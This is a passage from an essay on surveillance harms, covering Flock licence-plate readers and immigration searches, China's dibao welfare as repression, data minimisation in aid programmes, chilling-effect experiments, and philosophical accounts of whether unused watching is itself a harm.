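Flock Safety sells number-plate readers to police forces and private customers. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported them in more than 5,000 American communities. A camera photographs each passing car, software reads the plate, and Flock stores the reading on its servers. Each reading shows where a car was, and so probably where its driver was.

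Police can use these readings to get an alert when a camera sees a plate on a "hotlist". *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), explains that police forces commonly use FBI hotlists on topics such as "Stolen Vehicle" and "Missing Person". One of the lists used across the country contains immigrants sought by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. The camera does the same thing for each list, so whether an alert leads to a rescue, a recovered car or a deportation depends on who put the plate on the list and why.

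Police can also search the stored readings to find out where a car has been. The ACLU of Maine, a civil liberties group, points out that even the police chief of the smallest town can search nationwide. Officers enter a purpose for each search, and in 2025 researchers obtained a large set of these entries. 404 Media found that local officers had run searches for "immigration" and for other ICE investigations, although ICE had no formal contract with Flock at the time.

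Soon afterwards, a case in Texas showed how little outsiders can learn from those stated purposes. The Barbed Wire (2025) recounts 404 Media's discovery that the sheriff's office in Johnson County had used Flock to look for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety and deputies were looking for a missing person. Flock repeated this and called the press coverage misleading. But EFF later obtained documents showing that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus", logged evidence of the abortion and consulted prosecutors about possibly charging her. Because a search for a woman in danger looks the same in Flock's system as a search for a suspect, outsiders learned of the investigation only from police and court records, months after the search.

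Flock has since paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies and stopped federal users from running statewide or nationwide searches, according to the Independent. Its customers can now block outside searches that concern civil immigration enforcement, abortion or transgender healthcare, and everyone who searches must name a category of offence. However, local police can still run searches for immigration enforcement. Ban the Cams' *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* (2026), a post on a campaign site, cites public records of 38 immigration searches that Florida's wildlife police made in January 2026. Florida has deputised state officers to enforce immigration law, so the same officer can do both state police work and immigration enforcement. The Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026) reports that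 ICE had cooperation agreements with police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions by August 2026.

Not everyone regards these searches as repression. Immigration enforcement is lawful, and the Washington Examiner describes the arrangement as a legal way around Flock's refusal to deal with ICE. Cities that object have often promised their residents not to help with immigration enforcement. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* notes that signing up with a contractor that does help conflicts with that promise, but the essay favors changing immigration law over hiding the data. It also describes a possible benefit for people whom ICE stops by mistake. If agents could check a national face recognition database on the spot, they would have no excuse for holding a citizen or a legal resident, but the same database could flag every person without papers who went out in public.

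There is no good estimate of how often police misuse license plate readers or stop the wrong person because of them. Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), from a libertarian law firm, lists more than 100 incidents, including officers who stalked romantic partners and police who stopped or detained the wrong people. The database includes only cases that came to light, and without the number of searches and alerts it cannot show how common such abuse is. There is also no matching count of the missing people the cameras helped to find, though Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reports that the readers are popular with police for solving crimes.

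A town council may approve the cameras to catch car thieves, but an officer a thousand miles away can search the records for a different purpose. Some councils have cancelled their contracts after concluding that they cannot control this. Techdirt reported that police in Redmond and Lynnwood, in Washington State, temporarily switched their systems off. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the journalist Sam Biddle said that opposition to Flock now comes from the entire political spectrum.

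### China's dibao benefit

In the phone and camera cases, aid and repression were separate acts, such as a payment and a summons, or a rescue and an arrest. They are harder to separate in China's minimum living standard guarantee, known as dibao, which pays cash to people whose income falls below a threshold that local governments set. Officials therefore need to know a household's income, and on paper they use it only to determine whether it falls below the threshold.

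The political scientist Jennifer Pan argues in *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020) that officials also use dibao to keep order, by directing it to people they consider likely to cause trouble. Pan calls this "repressive assistance". The book's chapter *Repressing with Social Assistance* describes how the benefit gives officials more contact with these people, which makes surveillance easier, and makes them obliged to the state and dependent on it.

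Suppose an official thinks that a man in the neighbourhood may organise a protest, and arranges dibao for him. The official now has a reason to visit regularly to check that the man still qualifies, and each visit also reveals whether he is at home, whether he has found work and who else is there. The man needs the money, so he has a reason to answer politely. The same payment raises his income and reduces his freedom, so there is no separate act of repression for a rule to forbid.

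Pan's evidence on whether this works as repression is mixed. A national survey and official announcements about dibao suggest that the practice may not reduce protest on average among the people it targets, although it deters some of them from specific activities. The USC US-China Institute's *Jennifer Pan on China's Welfare Program for the Urban Poor* adds that it can provoke unrest among people refused the benefit and damage the government's reputation for competence. Dibao is more than a means of control. *Buying time*, a review in China Books Review, calls the programme "partially coopted" and describes a state often willing to bargain with people who make small challenges to its authority.

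The South China Morning Post links Pan's theory to a long-standing puzzle about Dibao. Its eligibility standards are opaque, and a 2012 study by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences found that only 20–30% of entitled households received it. Low coverage is weak evidence of repression, because Novissi had no repressive purpose and probably reached a smaller share of the poorest people in its area. Pan's argument depends on who gets the money among equally poor people.

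Defenders of the use view can draw on that comparison to reply that dibao involves two decisions, whether a household is poor and whether it is troublesome, and that only the second is objectionable. If the state automatically paid everyone below the threshold, it could help the man without gaining power over him. This reply is right in principle, so dibao does not refute the moral claim, since the harm still comes from what officials do. But dibao does undermine a common way of applying the claim, sorting uses under headings such as "welfare" and "policing" and allowing the first. An auditor who looked at the man's file would find a poor household that had received the benefit it was due. To find the repression, the auditor would have to know why officials chose him over his equally poor neighbour, which they have no reason to write down.

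### Does aid need the same data?

The Novissi aid programme and a police force hunting protesters may start from the same phone company log, but they need different parts of it. Much of the Togo model's accuracy came from where people made their calls, counted across the country's 40 prefectures. With those location statistics alone, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.35 with the survey's measure of poverty, compared with 0.41 when all the data was included. Police can't tell whether somebody attended a protest from knowing that they make most of their calls in a poor district. They need records of which phones used a mast near the protest that evening.

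Some kinds of aid do not need data about individuals at all. After an earthquake or an outbreak of violence, a government may only want to know which regions people are fleeing. *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response* (2023) tested whether phone data could answer that question under differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to published totals. The method guarantees that for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by a single trip, and any set of possible results *S*,

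$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

Here *M* is the noisy calculation, and a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. The test used ε = 0.5, so adding or removing one trip could change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.65. In simulations with phone records from real disasters and attacks, choosing regions for aid from the noisy totals was still 90–100% accurate. The guarantee covers single trips, so it is weaker for someone who makes many, but nobody could use such totals to summon people who had stopped by a river.

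Targeting cash to individuals requires a score for each person, but it does not require phone companies to hand over their logs. In Bangladesh, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues asked households for consent and gave the phone companies' staff a program that calculated 1,578 statistics from the records of those who agreed. The researchers never saw the raw logs, and the companies never saw the unencrypted survey answers. In Togo, people who took part in the phone survey consented to having their answers matched with their records, but the model then scored every subscriber in the country. Fewer than one in twenty of those subscribers tried to register for the rural payments. A programme could instead wait until someone applies and score only that person.

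A poverty programme has no reason to keep old phone logs once it has calculated its scores, because Aiken and colleagues found that a model or phone data about 18 months out of date lost much of its advantage. But deletion would have done little to protect the protesters in Beijing, whom the police phoned within three days. The Togo model used seven months of records, so a rule that made phone companies erase their logs after 30 days would have hindered Novissi more than the Beijing police, unless the companies calculated the statistics as they went along. Deletion might help more in Iran, where a researcher said that officials might visit people a month or two later, provided that nobody had already copied out a list of names.

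A number-plate camera can still spot stolen cars if it immediately discards readings of plates that are not on a hotlist. Discarding them would have prevented the search in Johnson County, which relied on stored readings, but it would also make it harder to trace a missing person's last journey. It would not protect immigrants on ICE's hotlist, because the camera would still match their plates as they drove past.

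Aid programmes can also create data useful for repression. The logs that Togo's phone companies gave the researchers contained phone numbers but no names. Applicants to Novissi, however, had to link a SIM card to a voter ID, and about 1.6 million people registered over the life of the programme. China requires the same link by law. Aiken and colleagues report no use of Togo's registrations against anyone, and the payments could hardly have reached the right people without some form of identification. But the registrations would help a later government identify who had been near a particular phone mast.

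An aid programme that handles records carefully protects only its own copy. *Surveillance and profiling of protesters under the interim government* (2025), a briefing by the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA), cites the UN human rights office on Bangladesh's telecommunications monitoring centre, which gives police and intelligence agencies "extensive and unchecked access to surveillance information". The briefing does not show that these agencies used phone logs to trace protesters. But the phone companies that calculated anonymous statistics for GiveDirectly's payments operated under this surveillance system, and they would have kept call records for their own business even without the aid programme.

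## What being watched does to people before the data are used

In October 2018, Chula Vista, California, became the first American city to send drones to emergency calls. The drones have since flown about 20,000 times. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to Jon Penney's 2025 book, describes the residents' reactions. Some support the drones. Others feel constantly watched or are afraid to use their backyards, and one reports persistent anxiety and lost sleep. The police may never have taken any action against these people, and a drone overhead may have been on its way to someone else's emergency.

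In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2010), the legal scholar Ryan Calo sorts nearly all privacy harms into two categories. Subjective harm is the unwanted perception of observation, meaning the anxiety, embarrassment or fear people feel when they believe someone is watching them. Objective harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information against the person it concerns, as when a thief uses stolen card details or prosecutors rely on a driver's blood sample. Calo compares the two to assault and battery. In American law, assault is the apprehension of unwanted physical contact and battery is the contact itself, and either can happen without the other.

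The view that harm depends on use accounts easily for objective harm. It accounts less easily for subjective harm, which can occur without use and even without collection. Calo cites an experiment in which shoppers buying embarrassing products felt more uncomfortable when a dummy camera pointed at the till. The camera recorded nothing, so the shoppers' belief that they were being watched was enough to disturb them.

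Courts disagree about whether to recognise such harm. Germany's Constitutional Court has reasoned that a person who is unsure whether someone is recording deviant behaviour "will try not to attract attention by such behaviour". *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) reports that the court also found that merely retaining telephone traffic data can create a "feeling of permanent control". American courts have been much less receptive, as in two Supreme Court decisions that Eddington describes in *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* (2026). In 1972 the Court dismissed a challenge to the Army's domestic intelligence work because the deterrent effect of a programme's mere existence was too speculative. In 2013 it rejected a challenge by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not prove that the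 National Security Agency (NSA) had collected their communications, although the agency's secrecy made such proof almost impossible to obtain.

### From a news story to an unasked question

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech, searches or actions because they think someone is watching them. *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022) proposes a model of how this happens online. A data scandal in the news, or an advertisement that seems too personal, reminds people that companies and governments record what they do, and they feel watched. They then expect something bad to follow from what they type, especially on a sensitive subject, though they may not know what. The search or comment becomes less appealing, so they abandon it. This can happen whether or not anyone is recording them.

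In *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition*, Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2026) analysed a survey of 898 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Overall, people who noticed tracking more, and people who expected worse consequences from it, reported holding back more. Neither a strong need to be online nor pressure from friends to take part weakened this pattern. But participants answered only once, so the results can't show which came first, and cautious people may be more likely to notice tracking.

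### Nineteen prompts in six weeks

*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 827 people, a representative sample of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. The researchers sent each person 19 prompts over six weeks in September and October 2023. Each prompt contained a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. Each time a person received a prompt, there was a random 70% chance that it would be a version about data tracking. Otherwise, it covered the same topic without mentioning tracking. For example, one plain article covered new abortion bans in American states, while the tracking version reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps because they feared how someone might use the data under those bans. Participants thought the study was about reading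 news online.

The researchers then asked participants how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the topic online, and whether they felt comfortable searching for information about it. Those who felt comfortable searching had to paste in a link to what they found. For some topics, the researchers also asked a personal question, such as whether the participant had had a Covid vaccination. Participants could say that they didn't feel comfortable answering it online.

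| Behaviour | Measure | Same person, after tracking news | People who saw more tracking news overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing an opinion | Comfort on a five-point scale | 0.17 points lower | No clear difference |
| Searching for information | Felt comfortable and pasted a link | Odds ratio 0.87 | Less comfortable |
| Disclosing personal information | Answered the personal question | Odds ratio 0.77 | No clear difference |

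These effects are small. If 60 people in 100 would otherwise have searched, an odds ratio of 0.87 means about 57 would. If 90 in 100 would have answered the personal question, an odds ratio of 0.77 means about 87 would. The fall in comfort with sharing opinions was about half the size of the gap between women and men in the same experiment. Responses also varied a good deal, and a few people became more comfortable after reading about tracking, perhaps out of defiance.

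Festic and colleagues take the mostly null differences between people as a sign that chilling is a passing reaction to circumstances. That may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence because exposure varied little from person to person. Nearly everyone saw news about tracking at around 13 of the 19 prompts.

The experiment mainly measured how comfortable people said they were. Participants also pasted a link and answered a question, but these actions are very different from deciding whether to post under one's own name. The treatment was news about tracking, and it did not increase the surveillance anyone was under. Some of that news also described what others might do with the data. A woman who reads about period trackers learns both that a record exists and that it could lead to prosecution, and either could cause her discomfort.

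The sizes of the effects are also puzzling. Participants rated statements such as "My every move is watched online", and news about tracking raised their agreement by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. If the feeling of being watched caused the whole fall in comfort with sharing opinions, each extra point of that feeling would have to lower comfort by more than four points, the full range of the scale. Perhaps the statements measured settled beliefs and missed brief alarm, or perhaps the articles made the topics themselves seem more dangerous.

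### Wikipedia after Snowden, and some null results

The best-known evidence about actual behaviour is more than ten years old. Penney compared traffic to 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles before and after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, covering more than 81 million page views. Traffic fell significantly. Eddington puts the drop for terrorism-related articles at 20% and reports that it lasted. The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker made a similar comparison of Google searches in 41 countries and found declines both for terms that might interest a government and for terms that were merely personal.

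These studies recorded what people did, which is a great advantage over asking them how comfortable they feel, but they could not record why. They also show how much depends on publicity. The NSA's programmes were already running before June 2013, but readers didn't know about them and kept reading. Secret surveillance can't chill people who don't know it exists, whatever else is wrong with it.

Other studies have found little or no effect, as Festic and colleagues show in their review. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) ran an experiment with 500 students in Austria, most of them women. They taught some students facts about data collection and others practical privacy skills, but neither lesson significantly changed behaviour. The students who learned the facts experienced less chilling over time. Knowing how tracking works is evidently different from feeling in danger, and accurate knowledge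 may replace vague dread with a smaller, more specific worry.

A survey of 504 people in Hong Kong, before and after the national security law took effect, found no direct fall in political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but their fear led them to guard their privacy more carefully, and they became more politically engaged.

Social scientists have shown that news of surveillance makes some people hold back on some subjects, usually by modest amounts. Eddington concludes that they have proved what the Supreme Court called speculative, but how much lawful speech a permanent system suppresses is much harder to know, because there is rarely an unwatched population to compare with. Some of the restraint is also sensible. Festic and colleagues note that people who withhold personal information may be protecting themselves against a real risk.

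### A reminder in Kazakhstan

The stakes are higher under an authoritarian government. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, less than two years after a crackdown on mass protests in which hundreds died. One group read a reminder that the government could access information about their online activity, a second read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a control group read ordinary instructions. Everyone then judged whether three things were justified: joining protests for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week served as a check.

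The reminder raised the share who preferred not to answer the sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points on average. Most of the increase came from the question about protest, which 28.6% of the control group declined to answer. The reminder had no effect on how many people declined the question about working hours. Its effect was larger among people who followed foreign media (6.1 points) than among those who didn't (0.9 points). Karpa suggests that informed people know better which opinions are risky. But people who didn't follow foreign media were more likely to decline even without the reminder, so it may have had less room to raise their rate.

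It is hard to predict who will censor themselves under surveillance. Social Science Space (2016) describes research in which people who saw value in government monitoring of social media suppressed their opinions most, while those who opposed it hardly did so. People who say they have nothing to hide may therefore still withhold their opinions.

Karpa's reminder, like the Swiss articles, was a few lines of text shown to people who already had years of experience with surveillance. Many people in the control group may have kept quiet because of surveillance even without the reminder, so the reminder's effect doesn't measure everything surveillance does in Kazakhstan.

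### Getting used to it

When surveillance is permanent, its lasting effect matters more than people's first reaction. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2026) used two Chinese pilot surveillance projects that happened to coincide with national social surveys. New surveillance significantly increased citizens' compliance with the regime, but the effect then faded, and even stronger surveillance could not keep compliance at its initial level.

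Chen and Zhan attribute the fading to habituation and to people revising their estimates of the risk. These explanations have different implications for the use view. A person who habituates stops noticing the camera. A person who revises their estimate has broken a small rule, seen that nothing happened and concluded that officials don't act on most of what they record. That person's fear depended on how officials would use the recordings, and it went away when they didn't seem to use them. Chen and Zhan don't report in their summary how much each process contributed.

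Compliance is also broader than chilling, since it can include obeying reasonable rules. Chilling effects do not always fade. In the Swiss experiment, participants felt increasingly watched over the six weeks. Their comfort with sharing opinions still rose by roughly 0.2 points, but their comfort with disclosing personal information fell. According to Eddington, the drop in Wikipedia traffic persisted.

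People may also adapt in ways such studies miss. Someone who gave up discussing politics online years ago no longer reacts to a new camera or a reminder of surveillance, and a researcher could easily mistake the lack of reaction for indifference.

### Is a chill only the fear of use?

A defender of the use view can accept all these findings and reply, as before, that people fear some future use. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a mathematical model that fits this reply, in which people censor themselves to avoid punishment. How much they do so depends on how closely the authority watches, how much dissent it tolerates and how severely it punishes.

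A simpler formula is enough to show what is in dispute. Suppose that speaking is worth *b* to someone, that the chance of punishment is *p* and its severity *s*, and that *w* is any discomfort she feels just because someone is watching. She stays silent if

$$w + ps > b$$

According to the reply, people stay silent only because of the punishment they expect. Critics think being watched also has an effect of its own, so that some people would stay silent even if nobody could punish them. Most of the evidence doesn't show who is right, because news of surveillance tends to make people feel both more watched and more likely to be punished.

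Some evidence does suggest that people react to being watched because they fear how the data will be used. Karpa's respondents became more guarded about protest, which their government punishes, but not about working hours. A general dislike of observation might have made them more guarded about both. Calo himself thinks that subjective harm is "largely an apprehension about information-driven consequences".

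But Calo gives some exceptions. The presence of another person, even an imagined one, can cause a physical state of arousal, and embarrassment at being seen naked seems ingrained. Similarly, people searched Google less for personally sensitive terms after Snowden's disclosures, although few can have expected the NSA to punish them for an embarrassing medical question. They may just have disliked the thought of somebody reading it.

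Experiments with cameras suggest that this fear of judgement matters. *The Influence of the Presentation of Camera Surveillance on Cheating* describes earlier research in which people were more willing to help others when they could see a camera, but only if they had a strong need for approval and the camera could capture their behaviour. Whether their motive counts as fear of use depends on how use is defined. Calo treats a neighbour's bad opinion as an objective harm. But if use means a decision or action toward someone, a stranger who looks and thinks less of you has only had access to information about you. This kind of chill would then give more support to Königs's position, that access is objectionable in itself, than to the pure use view.

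Other reactions may involve no calculation. In *Big brother*, Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert (2024) showed people faces under conditions that delayed conscious perception. The 24 participants whom the researchers watched on closed-circuit television noticed the faces faster than 30 others did. The experiment was small, and noticing a face sooner does little harm in itself. But the participants had no obvious reason to expect a penalty, and they could not easily have chosen to react this way.

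Penney builds a broader theory on such reactions. He argues that people under threat conform to what they think others expect, often without realising it, because conformity kept their ancestors safe. If being watched triggers this reflex, good rules on how the data are used may not stop it. A defender of the view that harm depends on use could say that the reflex is still about use, since it evolved in response to real dangers. But dizziness at a height is also a reaction to danger, and people can feel it even behind a thick glass barrier.

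Even if *w* is zero, anyone who makes this reply still concedes a good deal, because the chill depends on what people believe about use, which can differ greatly from what officials do. Two cities could have identical cameras. In one, officials handle the footage scrupulously, but residents remember an earlier government that didn't. In the other, officials often abuse the footage and hide it well. Residents of the first city will hold back more. A strict new rule therefore reduces the chill only once people trust it. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed such effects as "self-inflicted injuries", which seems unfair when government secrecy prevents people from working out how afraid they should be.

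### Informers and software

If surveillance deterred people only because they feared punishment, it should make little difference who does the watching, as long as the punishment stays the same. Xu tested something close to this in 2019 with 539 students at two Chinese universities (*The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*). Participants read a story in which their university moves students to a worse dormitory and refuses to refund the price difference. The students in the story consider petitioning the Ministry of Education. All participants read that those who joined the petition could face interrogation and a demerit on their record. Some then read that the university used student informers, others that it used digital surveillance, and the rest that the university did not know who was taking part.

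Xu's main results come from the 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading about surveillance. Reading about informers lowered their trust in fellow residents by 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and reading about digital surveillance lowered it by 0.6. Informers also lowered approval of the university by 1.4 points, while digital surveillance had no clear effect on it. The share of students whom respondents expected to join the petition started at an average of about 44% and fell by 18 percentage points with informers and 16 with digital surveillance.

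The named punishment was the same in both stories, so it can't easily explain why informers did more damage to trust. Something about the watching must have mattered. The informers in the story betrayed their fellow students for personal gain, and the students may have minded that more than being observed.

Software surveillance caused little of that resentment but discouraged the petition just as much, which suggests that its effect came mainly from fear of consequences. On this evidence, the reply is more convincing for digital surveillance than for informers. The comparison with no surveillance is harder to interpret, because students who read that the university did not know who was taking part were free of both the watching and the risk of punishment.

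Xu's analysis also suggests that surveillance put students off mainly by making them expect others to stay away. Because a petition needs many signatures, a student who isn't afraid still loses her chance of a refund if her frightened neighbours don't sign. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* summarises an argument by the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who compares this kind of society-wide harm to pollution. *I started seeing shadows everywhere* (Stevens et al., 2023) found something similar in Zimbabwe, where surveillance eroded trust between people and made it harder for human rights defenders to organise.

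Xu concludes that digital surveillance can expand without provoking much resistance because it feels less intrusive. As AI replaces human listeners, people may resent surveillance less but still avoid protests. If so, their reduced discomfort would be poor evidence that surveillance was doing less harm.

### An assurance that nobody will act

To test whether people speak less freely because they are being watched or because they fear how the data will be used, researchers would have to remove the prospect of use while keeping the surveillance. They could tell one group that nobody was recording them, another that someone was recording and might act on it, and a third that someone was recording but nobody could ever act on it. The third group would have to believe this assurance. If they spoke as freely as the first group, fear of use would explain the chill. If they were as quiet as the second,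 being watched would be enough to silence them. A result in between would show roughly how much each contributed.

None of the studies described here does this, and no other published experiment seems to. Karpa's encryption message comes nearest, and it had no measurable effect on people's willingness to answer. But it promised confidentiality, which concerns who can see the answers rather than how they are used, and nobody received both the message and the reminder of surveillance. Respondents may also have doubted the promise, because they were paid through their phone numbers and Kazakhstan requires people to register SIM cards with an identity document. Karpa offers another explanation, that people react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it. If so, a government that has frightened its citizens will find it hard to reassure them with a promise. The null result does not show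 that people would stay silent if they believed the information would not be used.

The Swiss researchers later found some evidence that people hold back because they fear how their information will be used. They held group discussions with 33 of their participants, some of whom thought they held back more in everyday life than in the experiment because they trusted the university. The university was recording their answers, so their trust must have concerned who would see those answers or what would happen to them. However, participants gave these explanations months after the experiment, and nobody tested whether changing their trust changed their behaviour.

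Even a successful test would leave a practical problem. A university can win people's trust for six weeks, and it has little reason to punish them. A state would have to persuade people that no current or future official will ever use the archive against them.

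## Whether an unused power to watch is itself a harm

If surveillance is never discovered and the watcher does nothing with what he learns, neither fear of being watched nor use of the information can explain what is wrong with it. Doyle (2009), in *Privacy and perfect voyeurism*, considers a perfect voyeur who watches or listens in secret, and whom nobody ever discovers. Nobody makes public what he saw, either. Doyle concludes that this voyeur does nothing wrong, though he admits that the contrary intuition is stubborn.

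A real voyeur, Gerald Foos, defended himself in the same way. He purportedly spent decades secretly watching the intimate lives of guests at his motel in the Denver area, and he told the journalist Gay Talese that this was "harmless" because the guests were unaware of it. The philosopher David Boonin (2017) uses the case to ask whether a peeping Tom harms people who never discover him. Foos stopped being a perfect voyeur when Talese published a book about him, because former guests could then wonder what he had seen.

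Doyle thinks that voyeurism can do grave harm once it is discovered, and that to that extent it deserves severe punishment. Courts can only punish voyeurs who have been discovered, so his conclusion would change little in law. But the perfect voyeur is a hard case for the use view. He has access to intimate information and never uses it, so if he harms anyone, harm does not always depend on use.

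Whether Foos harmed a guest who never found out depends partly on what makes a life go well. If only experiences count, a guest who slept soundly and never heard of him lost nothing. If getting what she wants also counts, she is worse off, because she wanted no stranger to see her undress and one did. The judge Richard Posner, in *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, distinguishes a "pure" interest in concealing things about oneself from the fear that others will use them. He observes that most people are embarrassed if strangers see them naked, even when it has no further consequences, and calls this a brute fact of psychology. His observation explains why the guest would mind if she knew, but doesn't show that she is worse off if she never knows.

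Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, argue that the perfect voyeur leaves a person's security intact but still violates her privacy. In their view, people want privacy because they care how others see them. They show different sides of themselves to different people and learn from the response. Someone who wants to be witty tries a joke, and if nobody laughs, she may learn that she isn't. The voyeur sees what she never chose to show, and she can neither influence his opinion of her nor learn from it. This describes well what he takes, but one hidden spectator hardly disturbs how she learns about herself, since her friends respond to her as before. The loss would be far greater if everyone she met already knew everything about her.

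### A false picture of the situation

Stanley Benn's 1971 essay *Privacy, freedom, and respect for persons* gives a different reason for objecting to secret observation. It opens with two people who retire to the bushes and decide what to do there expecting that nobody will see them. A spy hiding in the next bush makes that expectation false without their knowing. In Benn's view, the spy deceives them about their situation, so they can't decide for themselves what to do in front of him. Even if they go home happy, he has failed to respect them as people who make their own choices. Moreham (2014), in *Beyond Information*, quotes Benn's remark that people in such cases are treated "as objects or specimens".

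An audience can change what a person is doing. A manager who criticises an employee in front of the whole office does something different from one who says the same words behind a closed door. If a stranger is secretly listening at the door, the manager is wrong about what he is doing, because he thinks the criticism is private.

However, people often misunderstand their situation without anyone wronging them. Benn's couple might have been in full view of the path, and a walker who glanced over would have done nothing wrong. The objection must therefore be to the spy's deliberate concealment. Doyle finds Benn's case against the perfect voyeur unsuccessful. *What Peeping Tom Did Wrong* (2011) takes a middle position, counting deceit among the troubling features of voyeurism but calling it "something of a moral misdemeanor".

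Benn's argument applies directly to secret programmes such as those the NSA ran before 2013, when people were mistaken about who might be reading their messages. It is much weaker against a government that announces its cameras, however many it installs. It also supports the claim that surveillance wrongs people better than the claim that it harms them.

Deception can't explain every objection to unused recordings. Moreham describes a Greek case in which someone photographed a day-old baby in a sterile hospital unit without the parents' consent. Nobody suggested that the pictures had been or would be passed on, but the European Court of Human Rights still held that the Greek courts had failed to protect the child's private life. A newborn can't be deceived about its situation and doesn't fear cameras. The Court reasoned that without consent at the time, part of the child's personality would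 stay in someone else's hands, and the child would have no control over what that person later did with it. The complaint is therefore about what another person has become able to do. The Court also treats storing private information as an interference with private life even if nobody uses it, although governments can sometimes justify the interference.

### Reiman's four risks

In *Driving to the Panopticon* (1995), the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman wrote about plans for intelligent highways that would log where each car went. The Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a round prison in which one guard at the centre could see every cell. It would work even with no guard there, provided the prisoners knew they were visible. Reiman feared that travel records, combined with records of purchases, phone calls and illnesses, would make a whole life visible from a single point. He listed four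 risks.

| Risk | What a person may lose | Does it need a use? | Must the person know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic loss of freedom | Jobs, benefits or friends, through pressure or blackmail | Yes, or the fear of one | Only if fear is what stops them |
| Intrinsic loss of freedom | The choice of who has access to them, and the ability to act spontaneously | No | Not to lose the choice, but to lose spontaneity |
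| Symbolic risk | Recognition as the owner of their own body, thoughts and actions | No | Not for the insult, but for the effect on how they see themselves |
| "Psycho-political metamorphosis" | An inner life independent of convention | No | Yes |

Reiman's fourth risk is that people who always feel visible would act conventionally, then come to think and feel conventionally, until nothing in them was tempted to rebel. He admitted that this was the most speculative risk on his list. It exists even if no one uses the records, but like much of the rest of the list, it depends on people knowing about them. Reiman concluded that the risks come from "the knowledge that one is visible".

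If nobody knows about the surveillance and nobody acts on it, two losses remain, and one is the insult. Reiman regards privacy as a social ritual through which people show that they recognise each other as owners of themselves. A peeping Tom denies his victim that recognition even if she is unaware of him and he never uses what he sees. He insults her without her knowledge, as people do when they insult someone behind their back. Reiman says that this kind of spying "insults rather than injures", which makes it a wrong without a harm.

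The other is the loss of a choice. A woman can decide who learns her medical history only if others cannot look it up whenever they like. Once an official can open her file at his discretion, she no longer has that choice, even if he never opens it and she never hears of him. Of the items on Reiman's list, this comes closest to a harm done by an unused power.

### The kind husband

Political philosophers known as republicans, who have no connection with the American party, think an unused power to watch people makes them less free. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit traces their idea of freedom to ancient Rome. On this account, someone dominates you if they have the power to interfere in your choices and you do not control that power, whether or not they use it.

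Two of Pettit's examples show how domination differs from interference. Roberts (2019) retells the first in *Privacy in the Republic*. A smoker who wants to quit tells his friends to put out any cigarette they see him light. They interfere with him repeatedly, but on his instructions, so they don't dominate him. The second comes from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* and appears in a commentary by John Danaher for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Torvald dotes on his wife Nora and hardly ever interferes with her choices, though the law would let him forbid her a great deal. Pettit considers Nora unfree because she can do as she likes only while it pleases her husband.

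Roberts extends this account to privacy. Suppose a man secretly reads your browsing history and finds something shameful. He tells a friend, and a third person overhears. None of them mentions it to you or acts on it. If freedom is the absence of interference, you are as free as before. You don't know you have been exposed, so a liberal can't say that the knowledge has made you self-conscious and stopped you acting as yourself. Roberts says that all three now have power over you. They could close off a job by telling an employer, penalize a choice by threatening to talk, or steer you by playing on your fears. Your options depend on their goodwill, whether or not you know it. *How to be free when the state is watching* also finds the republican account better than the liberal one at explaining how mass surveillance limits freedom.

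Roberts is less persuasive about how bad this loss is when nobody notices it. He considers the philosopher David Archard's objection that only a weak personality would be unable to act merely because others know her secrets. Roberts replies by citing surveys in which people rank privacy very highly and interviews in which they describe strong emotional reactions to losing it. This is a fair answer to Archard, but it covers only people who know they have lost privacy. Someone who doesn't know feels no anxiety and doesn't change her plans. She has lost only freedom in Pettit's sense, and a reader who values freedom only for what it lets people do and feel may not count this as a loss.

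Hoye and Monaghan (2018) argue in *Surveillance, freedom and the republic* that indiscriminate state surveillance is dominating because it demands "universal ingratiation" from citizens, who must follow unwritten norms of fear and suspicion. Here too, it matters whether people know about the power over them. Nora ingratiates herself with Torvald because she knows he could stop her. People who have never heard of an archive have no reason to ingratiate themselves with its owner. This part of the argument therefore belongs with chilling effects, while Roberts's version applies to secret archives.

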